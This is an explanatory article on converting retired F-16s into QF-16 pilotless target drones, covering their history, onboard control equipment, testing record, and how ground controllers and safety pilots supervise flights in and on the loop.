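# Retired fighter jets flown without a pilot on board: how they are converted, and why people still supervise them

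## What these aircraft are and where they came from

Pilotless fighter conversions are retired combat jets fitted with radio links and flight computers so that they can take off, fly and land with an empty cockpit. Air forces use most of them as full-scale aerial targets to test missiles. Two other uses have since developed. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the US Air Force has begun flying F-16s that can be controlled by AI agents (software, usually trained by machine learning, that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres), with a pilot in the cockpit ready to take over. China has converted 1950s-era J-6 fighters, apparently into one-way attack weapons, reportedly designated J-6W.

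The current American target is the QF-16, a retired F-16 that Boeing has converted to fly with or without a pilot. It first flew without one on 19 September 2013, from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Valencia, in *First unmanned QF-16 flight takes place*, describes a pilot who did the preflight checks, climbed out and locked the canopy from the outside. Thomas Mudge, a pilot controller with the 82nd Aerial Targets Squadron, then took control from a room on the opposite side of the base. The jet flew for about an hour and landed back at Tyndall. According to AIN's *Boeing, USAF Complete First Unmanned QF-16 Flight* (2013), it reached 40,000 feet and Mach 1.47, pulled more than 7 g and did a barrel roll over the Gulf of Mexico. The Air Force calls such a flight NULLO, for "not under live local operator".

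### Remote piloting, automatic routines and autonomy

People flew the jet remotely for much of the hour. According to Boeing (2013), two Air Force test pilots were at the ground station, and the takeoff and landing were automatic. The flight therefore combined remote piloting with automatic routines, and it helps to distinguish both from autonomy.

In remote piloting, a person on the ground decides on a turn and sends the command to the aircraft by radio. An automatic routine is a fixed procedure that the flight computer carries out once somebody has selected it. In altitude hold, the simplest example, the controller picks a height and the computer moves the control surfaces whenever the jet drifts above or below it. Automatic takeoff is a longer procedure of the same sort. With autonomy in choosing manoeuvres, the software assesses the situation, such as where the other aircraft is and how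 fast it is closing, and selects the turn or climb itself, in a sequence that nobody specified beforehand. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2013 flight suggests this kind of autonomy, but the F-16s with AI agents are an attempt at it.

A second set of terms describes what people can still do while the machine acts. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take a given action until a person commands or approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene or take over. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

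The first definition refers to "a given action," so it is a mistake to attach one of these labels to a whole aircraft, as people often do. A single target flight shows why. In September 2014 the Air Force shot down an unmanned QF-16 for the first time. Wright, in *Team Target hits QF-16 mark*, records an automatic takeoff from Tyndall, followed by air-to-air missile launches over the Gulf test range. During such a takeoff the computer steers while the ground controllers watch, so they are on the loop for steering. When a controller commands a turn over the range minutes later, that controller is in the loop for steering.

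If the radio link fails, the jet follows a stored recovery routine, and nobody on the ground can change what it does until the link comes back.

Every QF-16 carries explosive charges near the middle of the fuselage to destroy the aircraft if controllers can no longer fly it, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025). Such a system keeps a human in the loop if the charges fire only on a person's command, but not if they can also go off automatically. The QF-16 had no role in releasing weapons on that flight, because the missiles came from other aircraft.

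Human supervision matters more for newer uncrewed aircraft because they carry weapons. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) describes a July test in which a YFQ-44A, a purpose-built semi-autonomous combat drone, fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force says the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. These statements can both be true, since the human is in the loop for the decision to release the weapon. Whether a human also supervises the steps that follow depends on whether the operator can still call them off.

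### From radio-controlled bombers to the QF-16

People have been flying full-size aircraft with no one aboard for about a century. Johnsen (2017), in *No pilot?*, dates the first American flight of a converted aircraft to 1924, when a Navy floatplane took off from the Potomac River, flew a triangular course and landed again, all on commands from a radio operator. In the 1930s the Navy began using drones to test the anti-aircraft guns on its ships. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aerial Targets* (2024), the drones exposed weaknesses in the Navy's defences and gunnery training, which led the Navy to make several improvements to its ships' anti-aircraft weapons.

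During the Second World War, the Army Air Forces also turned ageing B-17 bombers into one-way weapons by packing them with explosives, under Project Aphrodite. Pilots took off, handed control to a crew in another aircraft and baled out. Several of the bombers never reached their targets, and Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., the future president's elder brother, died in a parallel Navy effort. Radio control still improved, and by 1946 the converted bombers, now called QB-17s, could take off and land with nobody on board. The military sent them to film the aftermath of two atomic explosions in the Pacific, where radioactivity made the air too dangerous for crews.

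From the late 1940s, pilotless aircraft were used mainly as targets. QB-17s flew against anti-aircraft missiles in New Mexico and Florida. Testers sometimes planned a near miss so they could recover the bomber, since a live warhead with a proximity fuze would have destroyed it without a direct hit. Wingtip cameras recorded how close each missile came. The Navy also used the F6F-5K, a conversion of its wartime Hellcat fighter, as a target, and controllers lost control of one over California in 1956. For a few weeks in 1952, the Navy tried the Hellcats as weapons. The carrier USS Boxer launched them with 1,000-pound bombs against targets in North Korea, while crews in Skyraider attack aircraft steered them from a distance. According to Johnsen, too few attacks succeeded to justify continuing.

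Piston-engined targets soon stopped resembling the aircraft an enemy would fly. The Air Force moved to the QF-80, a conversion of its first operational jet fighter, and replaced it from 1960 with the QF-104, which could be flown by a pilot in the cockpit or a controller elsewhere. The Navy flew QF-86 Sabres. The Air Force went on to convert the F-102 and the F-100, then built the QF-106, the QF-4 and the QF-16, each from a fighter that front-line squadrons had retired or nearly retired. China also converted a fighter, the MiG-15bis, into a target called the BA-5. According to Military Wiki's *BA-5*, guidance equipment took the place of the ejection seat, and fighter pilots and surface-to-air missile crews trained against the aircraft.

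### Why air forces shoot at real fighters

Most aerial targets are small, cheap drones rather than converted fighters. The Air Force's BQM-167A is roughly 20 feet long with an 11-foot wingspan (Newdick, 2026, *Air Force Wants Family Of Expendable Target Drones*), while a QF-16 is about 49 feet long with a wingspan of nearly 33 feet. The QF-16 can turn at 9 g and, unlike the BQM-167A, fly faster than sound.

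A target's size affects both how a missile behaves in the last moments of its approach and how much damage its warhead does. The best public explanation is in *Aerial Targets* (Delaney and Williams, 2005), a task force report from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. A full-size aircraft returns overlapping radar echoes from different parts of its airframe, which affect a radar-guided missile's final guidance and fuze in ways that the echo of a small, compact target does not. The damage depends on the blast, where fragments strike the airframe, and whether the missile body also hits. Engineers can detonate warheads next to replicas on the ground, but the task force thought that only tests combining the warhead, fuze, closing speed and geometry against a full-size target could give confidence that the warhead does enough damage. Such tests matter more for smaller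 warheads.

Simulation already replaces some flight tests against real targets. Early in the development of the AIM-120 missile, there were close to 100 full-scale flight tests a year. Later in its life there were fewer than ten, and computer models did most of the testing. Delaney and Williams consider this shift natural once engineers understand a weapon, but they object to relying on simulation from the start, because a simulation is only as good as the flights used to check it. New missiles therefore still require real targets, and QF-16s have served in tests of the newest American air-to-air missile, the AIM-260.

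US law also creates a demand for realistic targets, though it does not mention fighters. Wright cites Title 10, section 2366, which requires a missile to undergo lethality testing before full-scale production, and adds that the 82nd Aerial Targets Squadron is the Pentagon's only means of meeting the requirement. Congress renumbered the provision, which has been section 4172 since January 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a missile programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until "realistic lethality testing" is complete, and defines this as firing the missile at "appropriate targets configured for combat". The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The case for using full-size jets as the targets comes from the engineering argument about echoes and fragments.

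Old fighters meet that demand cheaply because the expensive part already exists. The task force put the unit cost of the QF-4 at $2.3 million. The QF-16 seems to have cost about the same or less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Production Lot 3 Issued* reports a $28.5 million order for 25 conversions, or about $1.1 million each, including four years of coverage for the drone-specific systems. TWZ's *QF-16 Zombie Vipers To Keep Flying And Dying Into The 2030s* gives a range of $1 million to $2 million. The whole contract had reached $318.7 million by the time of an order described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks Boeing to build uncrewed target drones*. That is about $2.5 million for each jet in the final fleet, which probably includes development and support.

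Delaney and Williams estimated that making a target drone safe for a pilot accounts for roughly a third of its $2 million cost, and urged the Air Force to drop the requirement. They conceded that having a pilot aboard makes it easy to deliver the jet to its test range, but argued that there are few such ranges and that an F-16's wings can be removed for transport by road. The Air Force kept the cockpit usable anyway. *Program Turns Old Fighters Into Unmanned Targets* (Reinlie, 2014) reports that this lets pilots fly the converted jets to Tyndall, test them carefully and use them to support other drone missions. The squadron later takes out the ejection seat and commits the jet to flying empty.

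Some targets also crash without being hit. In one year before the 2005 report, the services lost 197 aerial targets of all types in a programme of about 750 flights a year. Missiles and guns brought down 151, and the other 46 crashed.

### The QF-16 fleet and its missing successor

The same task force expected usable QF-4s to run out around 2011 and proposed the F-16 as an interim replacement. The QF-4s lasted until the end of 2016, and the interim replacement now looks close to permanent. The QF-16 first flew in May 2012, with a pilot aboard, and the Air Force declared it operational in September 2016. Boeing closed its conversion line in Florida in 2022 and continued at a second line in Arizona, beside the desert storage yard that supplied the airframes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Full-Scale Aerial Target* gives a total of 127 conversions, the last of them in late 2025. That last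 jet entered service as an F-16A in 1984 and had been in storage since 2007.

The Air Force wants to keep up to 90 QF-16s flying until at least 2035. If about 90 remain, shoot-downs, crashes and retirements have removed about 37 from the fleet. A QF-16 can survive being used as a target, because a missile without a warhead can hit it and leave it repairable, and a test can succeed without a hit. However, each jet typically has only about 300 flight hours left after conversion.

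More conversions look unlikely. Stocks of suitable older F-16s have dwindled, according to TWZ, while Ukraine, the US Navy and private companies that play the enemy in exercises all want them. A bigger problem is that a QF-16 does not look like a stealth fighter on radar. The Air Force has spent years seeking a target that does, with little success. In an earlier request to industry, covered in Janes' *USAF moves NGAT programme ahead with new RFI*, it aimed for a price below $10 million each. That ceiling is at least five times the cost of converting an old F-16. The first prototype of a related stealthy design crashed in October 2020. An Air Force spokesperson told TWZ that the service had neither identified nor funded a replacement.

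In August 2026 the Air Force again asked companies for ideas for new target drones, with responses due by 28 September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants New Family of Target Drones* describes three tiers, ranging from small drones that gunners can shoot down in large numbers to reusable jets that imitate modern fighters at supersonic speed. The request is an early step towards a new aircraft, and for now the only full-size target in American service is a fighter from the 1980s.

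## What is added to a fighter so that it can fly empty

Converting a stored F-16 into a QF-16 takes about eleven months. Air Force mechanics in Arizona spend roughly the first six making the jet airworthy again, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *F-16s being regenerated into drones* (2013). They inspect the structure, look for corrosion and fit a new engine. Boeing then spends five months on its part of the work, moving the jet through eight work areas, according to Avionics Magazine's *How Boeing Converts F-16s to Unmanned Configuration* (2016).

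*QF16* (Colucci, 2014) gives the most detailed public account of Boeing's work. Mechanics remove the gun, its loader and the ammunition drum, and put the main new computers in the empty ammunition bay. They also run about 3,000 new wires through an airframe with little spare room. Boeing did not build the F-16, so its engineers had to reverse-engineer the electrical connections, measuring voltages and currents.

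### The drone-peculiar equipment

The Air Force calls everything Boeing adds to the aircraft "drone-peculiar equipment". Robert Insinna (2010), then Boeing's QF-16 programme manager, defined the term in a conference briefing, *QF-16 Full Scale Aerial Target*. It covers the airborne equipment for commanding the jet remotely and recording how close a missile came. A briefing of the same title by Kevin Wise (2011), the QF-16's chief architect, shows how the parts connect. The table combines the two briefings with Colucci's article.

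| Equipment | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Command and telemetry unit | Radio commands from the ground; flight data from the aircraft | Commands to the onboard computers; flight data to the ground |
| Remote autopilot | Commands from the telemetry unit; navigation data | Commands and position data to the automatic flight control computer |
| Automatic flight control computer | Commands; measurements of height, speed and attitude | Stick, pedal and throttle commands |
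| Auto-throttle | Throttle commands | Movement of the engine throttle |
| Backup altimeter | Its own measurement of height | A second height reading |
| Payload control | Commands from the ground | Signals that operate jamming pods, chaff and flares |
| Miss-distance scoring | Radar echoes from an approaching missile, through nine antennas | The missile's path, to a separate ground terminal |
| Smoke system | A command from the ground | Pulses of smoke that make the jet easier to see |

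There is also a flight termination system, which can end the flight on command or automatically.

The remote autopilot's role is the least clear. Colucci says every command passes through it on the way to the automatic flight control computer. Wise places the control software inside the flight control computer and describes the remote autopilot mainly as a way to navigate more accurately. The design may have changed between 2011 and 2014. Much of the remote autopilot comes from other Boeing products. Its casing is from the C-17 transport, its software architecture is from the experimental X-45 combat drone, and some of its hardware and software is from a satellite-guided bomb.

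The scoring system collects much of the data that a missile test is meant to produce, and it plays no part in flying the jet. Its radar measures how far from the jet the missile passed and in which direction, and engineers use this to judge whether a live warhead would have gone off within lethal range.

### Three levels of control

Wise divides control of the aircraft into three levels, and a person can intervene at each of them.

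Software in the ground station manages the jet's path through the air. It compares the jet's reported position with the intended path and calculates corrections, for instance when wind pushes the jet sideways. Takeoff and landing also use this software. The government supplies the ground software, while Boeing wrote the software on the aircraft, and Wise identified integrating the two as an important risk to reduce.

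Software on the aircraft runs the mode logic and programmed manoeuvres. The mode logic determines which control routine is active and the order of steps in a sequence. The programmed manoeuvres include a barrel roll, a recovery to safe flight from any attitude, and a routine for when the link is lost. For a barrel roll, the controller selects the manoeuvre and the onboard software flies it.

The basic control laws also run on the aircraft, and each keeps one quantity at a chosen value. Wise lists laws for pitch, bank angle, speed and wings-level flight, and two for altitude. One altitude law uses air pressure, and the other uses a radar altimeter, which is more useful close to the ground or sea because it measures the distance to the surface directly.

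When software on the ground corrects the aircraft's trajectory, the measurement has to travel down to the station by radio and the correction has to travel back up, and any delay makes the control less precise. A basic control law on the aircraft needs no radio once it is running. Boeing therefore put the fastest corrections on board, along with the routine for a lost link, which has to work when the ground station can't reach the aircraft.

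### Following one command

The controller's console has a control stick, several command buttons and three screens, which show the aircraft's health, its position on a map and its performance. To keep the jet at 20,000 feet, for example, the controller selects altitude hold and the height, and the ground station transmits the command.

The signal travels by line of sight over a link with a range of 120 nautical miles, a Boeing spokesman told Air Force Magazine. By the standard formula for the radio horizon, an antenna at ground level can reach a jet at 20,000 feet out to about 174 nautical miles, so the curve of the Earth does not block the link at that altitude. At the full 120 miles, it would block the signal if the jet descended below about 9,500 feet.

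Two redundant transponders in the main avionics bay receive commands and pass them to the onboard computers. If the command is to hold 20,000 feet, the computers' mode logic activates the altitude control law, which compares the measured height with the commanded one and computes a correction.

Boeing has not published its equations. A patent held by Calspan, an aeronautical research company, sets out a comparable design in detail. Knotts and Ohmit (2009), in *Autonomous outer loop control of man-rated fly-by-wire aircraft*, use a standard method called PID control, which adds three terms:

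correction = (A × current error) + (B × sum of past errors) + (C × rate at which the error is changing)

If the jet is at 19,700 feet, 300 feet below its target, the A term commands a climb. If it is already climbing at 50 feet per second, the error is shrinking, so the C term reduces the correction and the jet levels off without overshooting. The B term removes small errors that persist, such as a jet settling 40 feet low. Engineers choose A, B and C beforehand and vary them with air pressure and airspeed, because the controls have more effect in fast, dense air.

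In the patent's design, the software calculates a desired acceleration, such as a pull of 1.1 g, and then finds the stick signal that would make the F-16's own flight control computer produce it. It repeats the whole calculation 64 times a second. Three processors can do the same work in parallel, and a voting routine takes the middle answer or discards one that is far from the others, so a single faulty processor cannot steer the jet.

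To make the QF-16 climb, the automatic flight control computer sends a stick command to the F-16's own flight control computer, which moves the tail surfaces. Climbing slows the aircraft, so a control law that holds speed would advance the throttle. Meanwhile, the telemetry unit transmits the new height to the console.

The controller chose the altitude of 20,000 feet (a human "in the loop") but only supervises the hundreds of small corrections that follow (a human "on the loop").

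### Why fly-by-wire made a difference

The QF-4 and the QF-16 do similar jobs and use largely the same ground stations, but engineers had to convert them differently because their flight controls differ. In the F-4, cables and pushrods carry the pilot's movements to hydraulic actuators, so the conversion has to turn remote commands into mechanical movement. The F-16 was built with fly-by-wire controls. Sensors turn the pilot's stick and pedal inputs into electrical signals, and a computer uses these and measurements of the aircraft's motion to calculate how the control surfaces should move.

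To convert such an aircraft, Knotts and Ohmit considered reprogramming the flight control computer, replacing it, or keeping it and feeding it imitation pilot signals. Reprogramming or replacing it would mean repeating many of the aircraft's original development tests on designs more than 20 years old, and much of the documentation had disappeared. The early F-16s that Boeing converted also have analogue flight control computers, which are even harder to reprogram. The inventors chose to keep the original computer. Their device produces the same electrical signals as the sensors on the stick and pedals, so the computer responds as if a pilot were moving them.

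Boeing's design follows the same principle. In Wise's diagram, the added equipment sends stick, pedal and throttle commands to the F-16's original computer, which stays in place. The aircraft therefore keeps the handling that its designers spent years testing, and Boeing only had to prove the equipment that replaces the pilot. That work was still new. Paul Cejas, Boeing's chief engineer for the QF-16, told Colucci that the QF-16 was the first fly-by-wire conversion of its kind.

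Unlike the other controls, the throttle had no electrical input to imitate, so the Calspan patent describes a motor-driven actuator in the cockpit that pushes the throttle lever. Boeing also added an auto-throttle.

Calspan's method disconnects the pilot's stick and pedals and puts the new device in their place. Boeing kept the stick and pedals working so that a safety pilot can ride along and take over.

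A usable cockpit lets a pilot fly the jet during development, a benefit that Delaney and Williams left out of their estimate when they objected to the added cost. A fault in new control software can destroy an empty jet, but a pilot on board can often switch the software off and fly home, so engineers keep the aircraft and a recording of the fault.

Even before an empty flight, a person can be in the cockpit when the engine starts. Boeing's support equipment includes a protective screen and a work stand that let the person climb out safely afterward.

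### From simulation to empty flight

Boeing began testing in simulation. Wise describes a central computer model of the aircraft from which engineers automatically generated both the flight software and the simulators used to test it. This saves work and prevents copying errors, but a mistake in the model could appear in both the software and the simulators. The two would then match, and only real hardware and real flights could expose the mistake.

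Suppliers tested their own units, and engineers then connected them in laboratories. At a BAE Systems laboratory in New York State, a person flew a simulated QF-16 through the real onboard computers, using a workstation with a stick, pedals and simulated instruments. An emulator took the place of the ground station. BAE later used the laboratory to check software updates and investigate faults found on the aircraft.

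Engineers then tested a converted jet on the ground. They put it on jacks and sent it commands that lowered the landing gear and moved the flaps and control surfaces. They also checked that its radios and electronics did not interfere with one another.

From May 2012, the jet flew with a pilot aboard. The early flights covered basic handling, and later ones tested the autopilot modes, programmed manoeuvres, automatic takeoffs and landings, aborted takeoffs and recovery from a lost signal. The team gradually extended the limits to supersonic speed and 9 g. The Air Force first cleared the aircraft for piloted flights, and Boeing used data from them to obtain permission for empty ones. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed empty flights only in segregated airspace off the Gulf Coast. The first empty flight took place in September 2013.

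This sequence gives good evidence that the design works. There is much less evidence from formal operational testing, which is meant to show how a system performs in realistic use. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that oversees such tests independently of the armed services, counted 99 test sorties by September 2014. Only four were dedicated operational tests, and only two of those had an empty cockpit, according to the *QF-16 FSAT* entry in DOT&E's 2014 annual report.

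The same report shows that the drone-peculiar equipment failed 25 times in 776.6 hours of operation, or once every 31.1 hours on average, while the Air Force required an average of at least 45 hours between failures. A typical mission in Wise's briefing lasts 1.2 hours. If failures occur at a steady rate, the equipment would fail on about one such flight in 26, compared with one in 38 if it met the requirement. An Army reliability model predicted almost no improvement by 2017.

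These figures include failures in all the added equipment, even those that endanger nobody, such as a broken scoring antenna that spoils a test. They therefore do not give the chance of losing control of the jet. DOT&E did not publish how many of the 25 failures affected the flight controls, the number that would matter most for safety. The Air Force prepared a second QF-16 as a backup for each planned sortie to keep tests on schedule.

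Boeing also supplied equipment for checking individual aircraft, since one can have faults even when the design works. A trailer-mounted test set checks each conversion before delivery and runs a full system test before a flight without a pilot. A smaller portable tester loads software and helps mechanics find the faulty unit.

The drone-specific equipment will need maintenance for years after the last conversion. TWZ reported on a contracting notice for a company to repair or replace this equipment across the fleet.

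### The wiring defects

In late June 2015 Boeing inspected a sample of the work on a QF-16 at its Florida plant and found poor workmanship in the new wiring. The faults were in the splices, where two wires join; the terminations, where a wire meets a connector; and the routing, the path a wire takes through the airframe. Inspectors then found similar problems in the first three production aircraft, which Boeing had already delivered to Tyndall. DOT&E's *QF-16 FSAT*, from the 2016 annual report, records that workers corrected the faults and that the programme was cleared to resume full service during fiscal 2016.

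The report does not link the defects to any crash or loss of control. They are worrying mainly because the aircraft had reached the squadron before anyone found them. A system test shows only that a signal travels the length of a wire on the day of the test. A weak splice can pass, then fail under vibration or in a 9 g turn, and a badly routed wire can take months to rub through its insulation. Finding such faults early requires somebody to look at about 3,000 wires.

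If a wire broke between the automatic flight control computer and the F-16's own computer, a ground controller could do little about it. The console could show that the jet had stopped responding, but sending another command down the same wire would not help. Redundant wiring and careful inspection protect against this kind of fault.

Government inspectors worked at the plant. In *AIMO St. Augustine celebrates 'Zombie Viper' delivery* (Alfaro, 2022), a quality specialist from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military contractors, describes working on the hangar floor every day to resolve production problems. Alfaro does not mention the 2015 defects, so it is unclear whether they led to closer inspection.

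### Cybersecurity of the command link

One drawback of feeding imitation pilot signals to the F-16's computer is that the computer responds to a stick signal in the same way whether the signal came from a pilot, an authorised controller or an intruder. Any protection against false commands therefore has to come before the computer, in the ground station, the radio link or the added equipment.

DOT&E recommends cybersecurity tests for every military system that sends, receives or processes electronic information, including wirelessly. The tests have two phases. In a cooperative assessment, testers work with the programme's staff to find weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a team acts as an attacker and tries to exploit them.

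The Air Force declared the QF-16 operational in September 2016, with 15 aircraft available. In its 2016 report, DOT&E found that the Air Force had not carried out the cybersecurity testing required by an August 2014 policy, and that the programme had no money to complete it, although the Air Force had paid Boeing to continue planning the tests.

Later Pentagon reports do not resolve the matter. DOT&E's 2017 and 2018 annual reports have no entry on the QF-16. DOT&E's *FY17 Activity Summary* lists the operational test plans the office approved that year, including cybersecurity plans for the F-35 and two versions of the C-130, but none for the QF-16.

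In its *Aerial Targets* budget request of May 2017, the Air Force sought $16.3 million for QF-16 development in 2018, up from $1.1 million the year before. It planned to spend the increase on making the jet a more realistic stand-in for enemy aircraft. The request left the QF-16's line for test and evaluation blank.

The tests may still have happened. Another budget could have covered them, and the Air Force might have classified the results. The command link may also be well protected. Insinna's slides mention encryption only for the scoring system, but a public briefing would probably leave out how Boeing secures the link. An attacker would also need to transmit within radio range of a jet over a guarded military range, or break into the ground station.

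The case for ground controllers as a safety measure holds only if no one else can command the aircraft, and no published test confirms this. A single round of testing would not settle the question for good, because each new version of the control software can introduce weaknesses. The Air Force scheduled two new versions of the Gulf range's software for 2017 and 2018, according to its February 2018 budget request.

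## How ground controllers fly a mission

Two people fly an empty QF-16 from a control station at Tyndall. The remote pilot, known as the X-ray, has the controls. A co-pilot, known as the Yankee, sits alongside and monitors the airspeed and the wider situation. Thomas Mudge, who took control of the first empty QF-16 in 2013, describes the job in The War Zone's *Flying QF-16 ‘Zombie Vipers’ That Were Born To Die*.

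The crew has no live video from the jet. Mudge flies using a screen of instruments, a copy of the head-up display a pilot would see in the cockpit, and a map. In *Brains behind the QF-16 spearhead AF aerial target drone program*, Cuttita also lists displays for failure codes, navigation and recovery.

Controllers also lack physical cues. A pilot in the cockpit who pulls too hard on the stick feels it at once and hears the jet's noise change, while a controller has to notice a number change on a screen. Mudge says this makes mistakes fairly easy, even for an experienced fighter pilot.

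Crews of the older QF-4 sat at two consoles on top of a tall yellow van beside the runway and divided the controls. One pilot handled climb, descent and the throttles, while the other steered left and right. They could land the jet by hand 75 feet in front of the van. The QF-16 takes off and lands automatically, so its crew does not need to see the runway, and the second person can watch instead of steering.

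Cuttita says in *Brawn behind the QF-16 spearhead AF aerial target drone program* that learning the system takes six months to a year. In October 2013, only three of Tyndall's 11 QF-4 pilots had trained to fly a QF-16 with no one on board. Controllers can do much of their practice in a simulator that combines a model of the F-16 with Boeing's actual autopilot code. Instructors can make parts of the simulated aircraft fail, and the controllers must work out what went wrong and respond.

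### From engine start to takeoff

On the day of a flight with no pilot on board, the squadron tows two jets, the intended target and a spare, to the "droneway", its runway for drones. Maintainers install the explosive charge that can destroy the jet in flight. Mudge checks from the console that the destruct system responds and that the radio frequencies and control system work.

About 45 minutes before launch, a maintainer climbs into the cockpit and starts the engine. The maintainer and Mudge then compare the cockpit instruments with the readings on the console, because once the cockpit is empty, the crew can't easily tell a faulty reading from a real fault in the aircraft. The maintainer climbs out and closes the canopy, and the crew calibrates the jet's reported position against the known GPS coordinates of its parking spot.

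A second QF-16, with a pilot aboard, takes off as the chase aircraft. Its pilot checks that the sea under the takeoff path is clear, and ground staff close Highway 98 at the end of the droneway. Mudge gives a one-minute call, runs up the engine and checks the instruments again. The chase pilot then calls "roll the drone".

Mudge releases the brakes and sets full power without afterburner. While the jet gathers speed, the chase pilot checks that it is running straight. Mudge waits for this check before pressing the automatic takeoff button. The computer lights the afterburner, raises the nose, retracts the landing gear and climbs away.

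The crew starts the takeoff routine (in the loop), then supervises while the aircraft steers itself (on the loop). Wise lists an aborted takeoff among the sequences stored on the aircraft, so a controller who sees a problem early enough has a way to stop the takeoff.

The chase pilot is the only person on the team who can see the moving jet up close, and the decision to continue depends partly on that pilot's reports. Without a chase pilot, a person in the control room would be a weaker safeguard.

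### Over the range and back

At 1,000 feet Mudge cancels the automatic mode and starts steering the jet. The screens are a poor substitute for the feel of the aircraft, so Mudge keeps as many other automatic modes engaged as possible, typically one that holds the speed and one that holds the pitch, to leave less to correct by hand.

The speed hold may not maintain the chosen speed in a hard turn because the engine may not produce enough thrust, and Mudge then has to change the power setting manually. A controller in such a turn is flying the turn directly (in the loop) while supervising the automatic control of speed (on the loop), and has to notice when the speed needs attention.

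While the QF-16 climbs, the crew of an E-9A, a small aircraft with a surveillance radar, looks for boats and sets up a firing track over clear water. Mudge gets the coordinates and flies the jet into the track, either by hand or automatically. With a single target, the crew typically uses manual modes.

After a missile reaches the jet, the controllers have to check whether it still responds to commands. On the day Mudge spoke to The War Zone, an F-35 had hit a QF-16 with an AIM-120. The target still had power and was still transmitting data, but nothing happened when Mudge pressed the automatic recovery button, and the safety staff destroyed it. Its controls had failed even though the radio link still worked, so the data reaching the console didn't prove that anyone could fly the aircraft.

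The Air Force sets aside about 20 QF-16 targets a year for live firing and loses only about six, according to The War Zone.

The return ends with an automatic landing, during which the controllers go back to supervising the steering. The QF-4 came down firmly and stopped by catching a cable. The QF-16 flares, raising its nose to slow the descent just before touchdown, and then uses its brakes. Engineers at Eglin Air Force Base had to adapt the QF-4's landing software to do this, and they delivered more than 40 software releases during testing. Mac MacWilliam, an operational test pilot on the programme, called the landing in September 2013 "probably the best landing I've ever seen".

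### What manual and automatic mean

In Wise's account of the ground station, a controller in manual mode can send stick and throttle movements or select an autopilot function such as altitude hold. In automatic mode, the ground station calculates the commands to follow a flight path. Cuttita describes the station transmitting pitch, roll, altitude and airspeed while the controllers monitor the flight and stand ready to take over.

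| Way of flying | What the controller does | What the computers do | Controller's place in the loop for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, with stick and throttle | Commands each turn, climb and change of power | Carry the commands to the jet and stabilise it | In the loop |
| Manual, with holds | Chooses a height, speed or attitude | Make the small corrections that keep it there | In the loop for the choice, on the loop for the corrections |
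| Ground station's automatic mode | Watches, and takes over if necessary | Follow the path and calculate the commands | On the loop |
| Sequence stored on the jet, such as takeoff | Starts the sequence and watches | Carry out the steps in order | On the loop while the link works |

The software on the aircraft receives commands by radio and handles them the same way whether a person produced them, in manual mode, or the ground computer did, in automatic mode. This simplifies testing, because engineers do not have to verify two versions of the onboard software.

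When the ground station is flying the jet along a path, a controller can take over by starting a manoeuvre, which disengages the automatic mode. The controller does not have to find a separate switch first, which helps when a missile has just damaged the jet. However, the controller still has to know what the aircraft was doing a moment earlier, and someone who has only been watching may take time to catch up.

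### Controlling several jets

Some tests need more than one target, for instance to check whether a missile follows the right aircraft. When Mudge's squadron flies two QF-16s, it uses the automatic modes because the system can fly the jets in formation.

The ground station tracks each jet, so it can compare their spacing with what the test requires and send each one its own corrections. A person flying by hand would have to do this using symbols on a map, without seeing either aircraft. At 500 knots a jet covers about 250 feet in 0.3 seconds, so small timing errors cause large position errors.

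Alvarez reports in *QF-16 drones provide live fire, joint training* that one pilot on the ground can control up to four QF-16s at once and keep them in precise formation. Other documents give limits for the whole control system instead. A U.S. Air Force notice from July 2000 puts the limit at four drones. Brown's 2008 briefing, *Gulf Range Drone Control System (GRDCS)*, puts it at six in any combination, which at the time meant QF-4s and the smaller BQM-167As.

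According to Brown's briefing, computers had by then taken over much of the work. The system stored more than 25 manoeuvres and could link them in sequence. Controllers could change a formation during the flight, and the software included routines for avoiding collisions and breaking away. The system could also track up to four aircraft firing missiles, four relay aircraft, two other aircraft and four missiles, and it could destroy the missiles in flight.

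One controller cannot steer four fighters by hand at the same time. The controller can choose the formation and order a manoeuvre, but computers have to fly it while the controller supervises all four jets. If one jet needs hand flying, the other three must stay on automatic control with less of the controller's attention.

The figure of four therefore measures what the automation can do when nothing goes wrong. It is not evidence that one person could handle two damaged jets at once. Mudge's account covers flights with one and two targets, and two people sit at the console even when only one empty jet is flying.

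### Rehearsing with a pilot aboard

The squadron also flies QF-16s from the ground with a safety pilot in the cockpit. The safety pilot keeps their hands off the controls from takeoff to landing while the remote pilot practises manoeuvres and recoveries from unusual attitudes. If something goes wrong, the safety pilot presses a paddle switch and takes control.

Such flights are routine. Lea says in *82nd ATRS* that the squadron calls them "cold missions". Lieutenant Colonel Paul Einreinhofer, the squadron's director of operations, told Alvarez that most QF-16 missions involve missiles that are not fired at the QF-16, and that a safety pilot rides along on these missions. With nobody aboard, it is harder to avoid bad weather and deal with malfunctions.

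In this arrangement, two people with different strengths supervise the jet. The remote pilot has the test plan and an overview of the test range. The safety pilot can see clouds, feel a vibration and hear a change in the engine, and can still fly the jet if the radio link fails. The remote pilot may be in or on the loop for steering, depending on the mode. The safety pilot is on the loop throughout.

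Before a live shot, the remote pilot also rehearses the exact profile that the testers want, with a safety pilot watching from the cockpit. The remote pilot later repeats it with the same control settings and the cockpit empty. Colonel Brian DeWitt, who commands the group that oversees the squadron, says they will have flown the profile a couple of times before anyone fires the missile. A mistake in the plan, such as a turn that the jet cannot complete at the chosen speed, should show up while somebody on board can still correct it.

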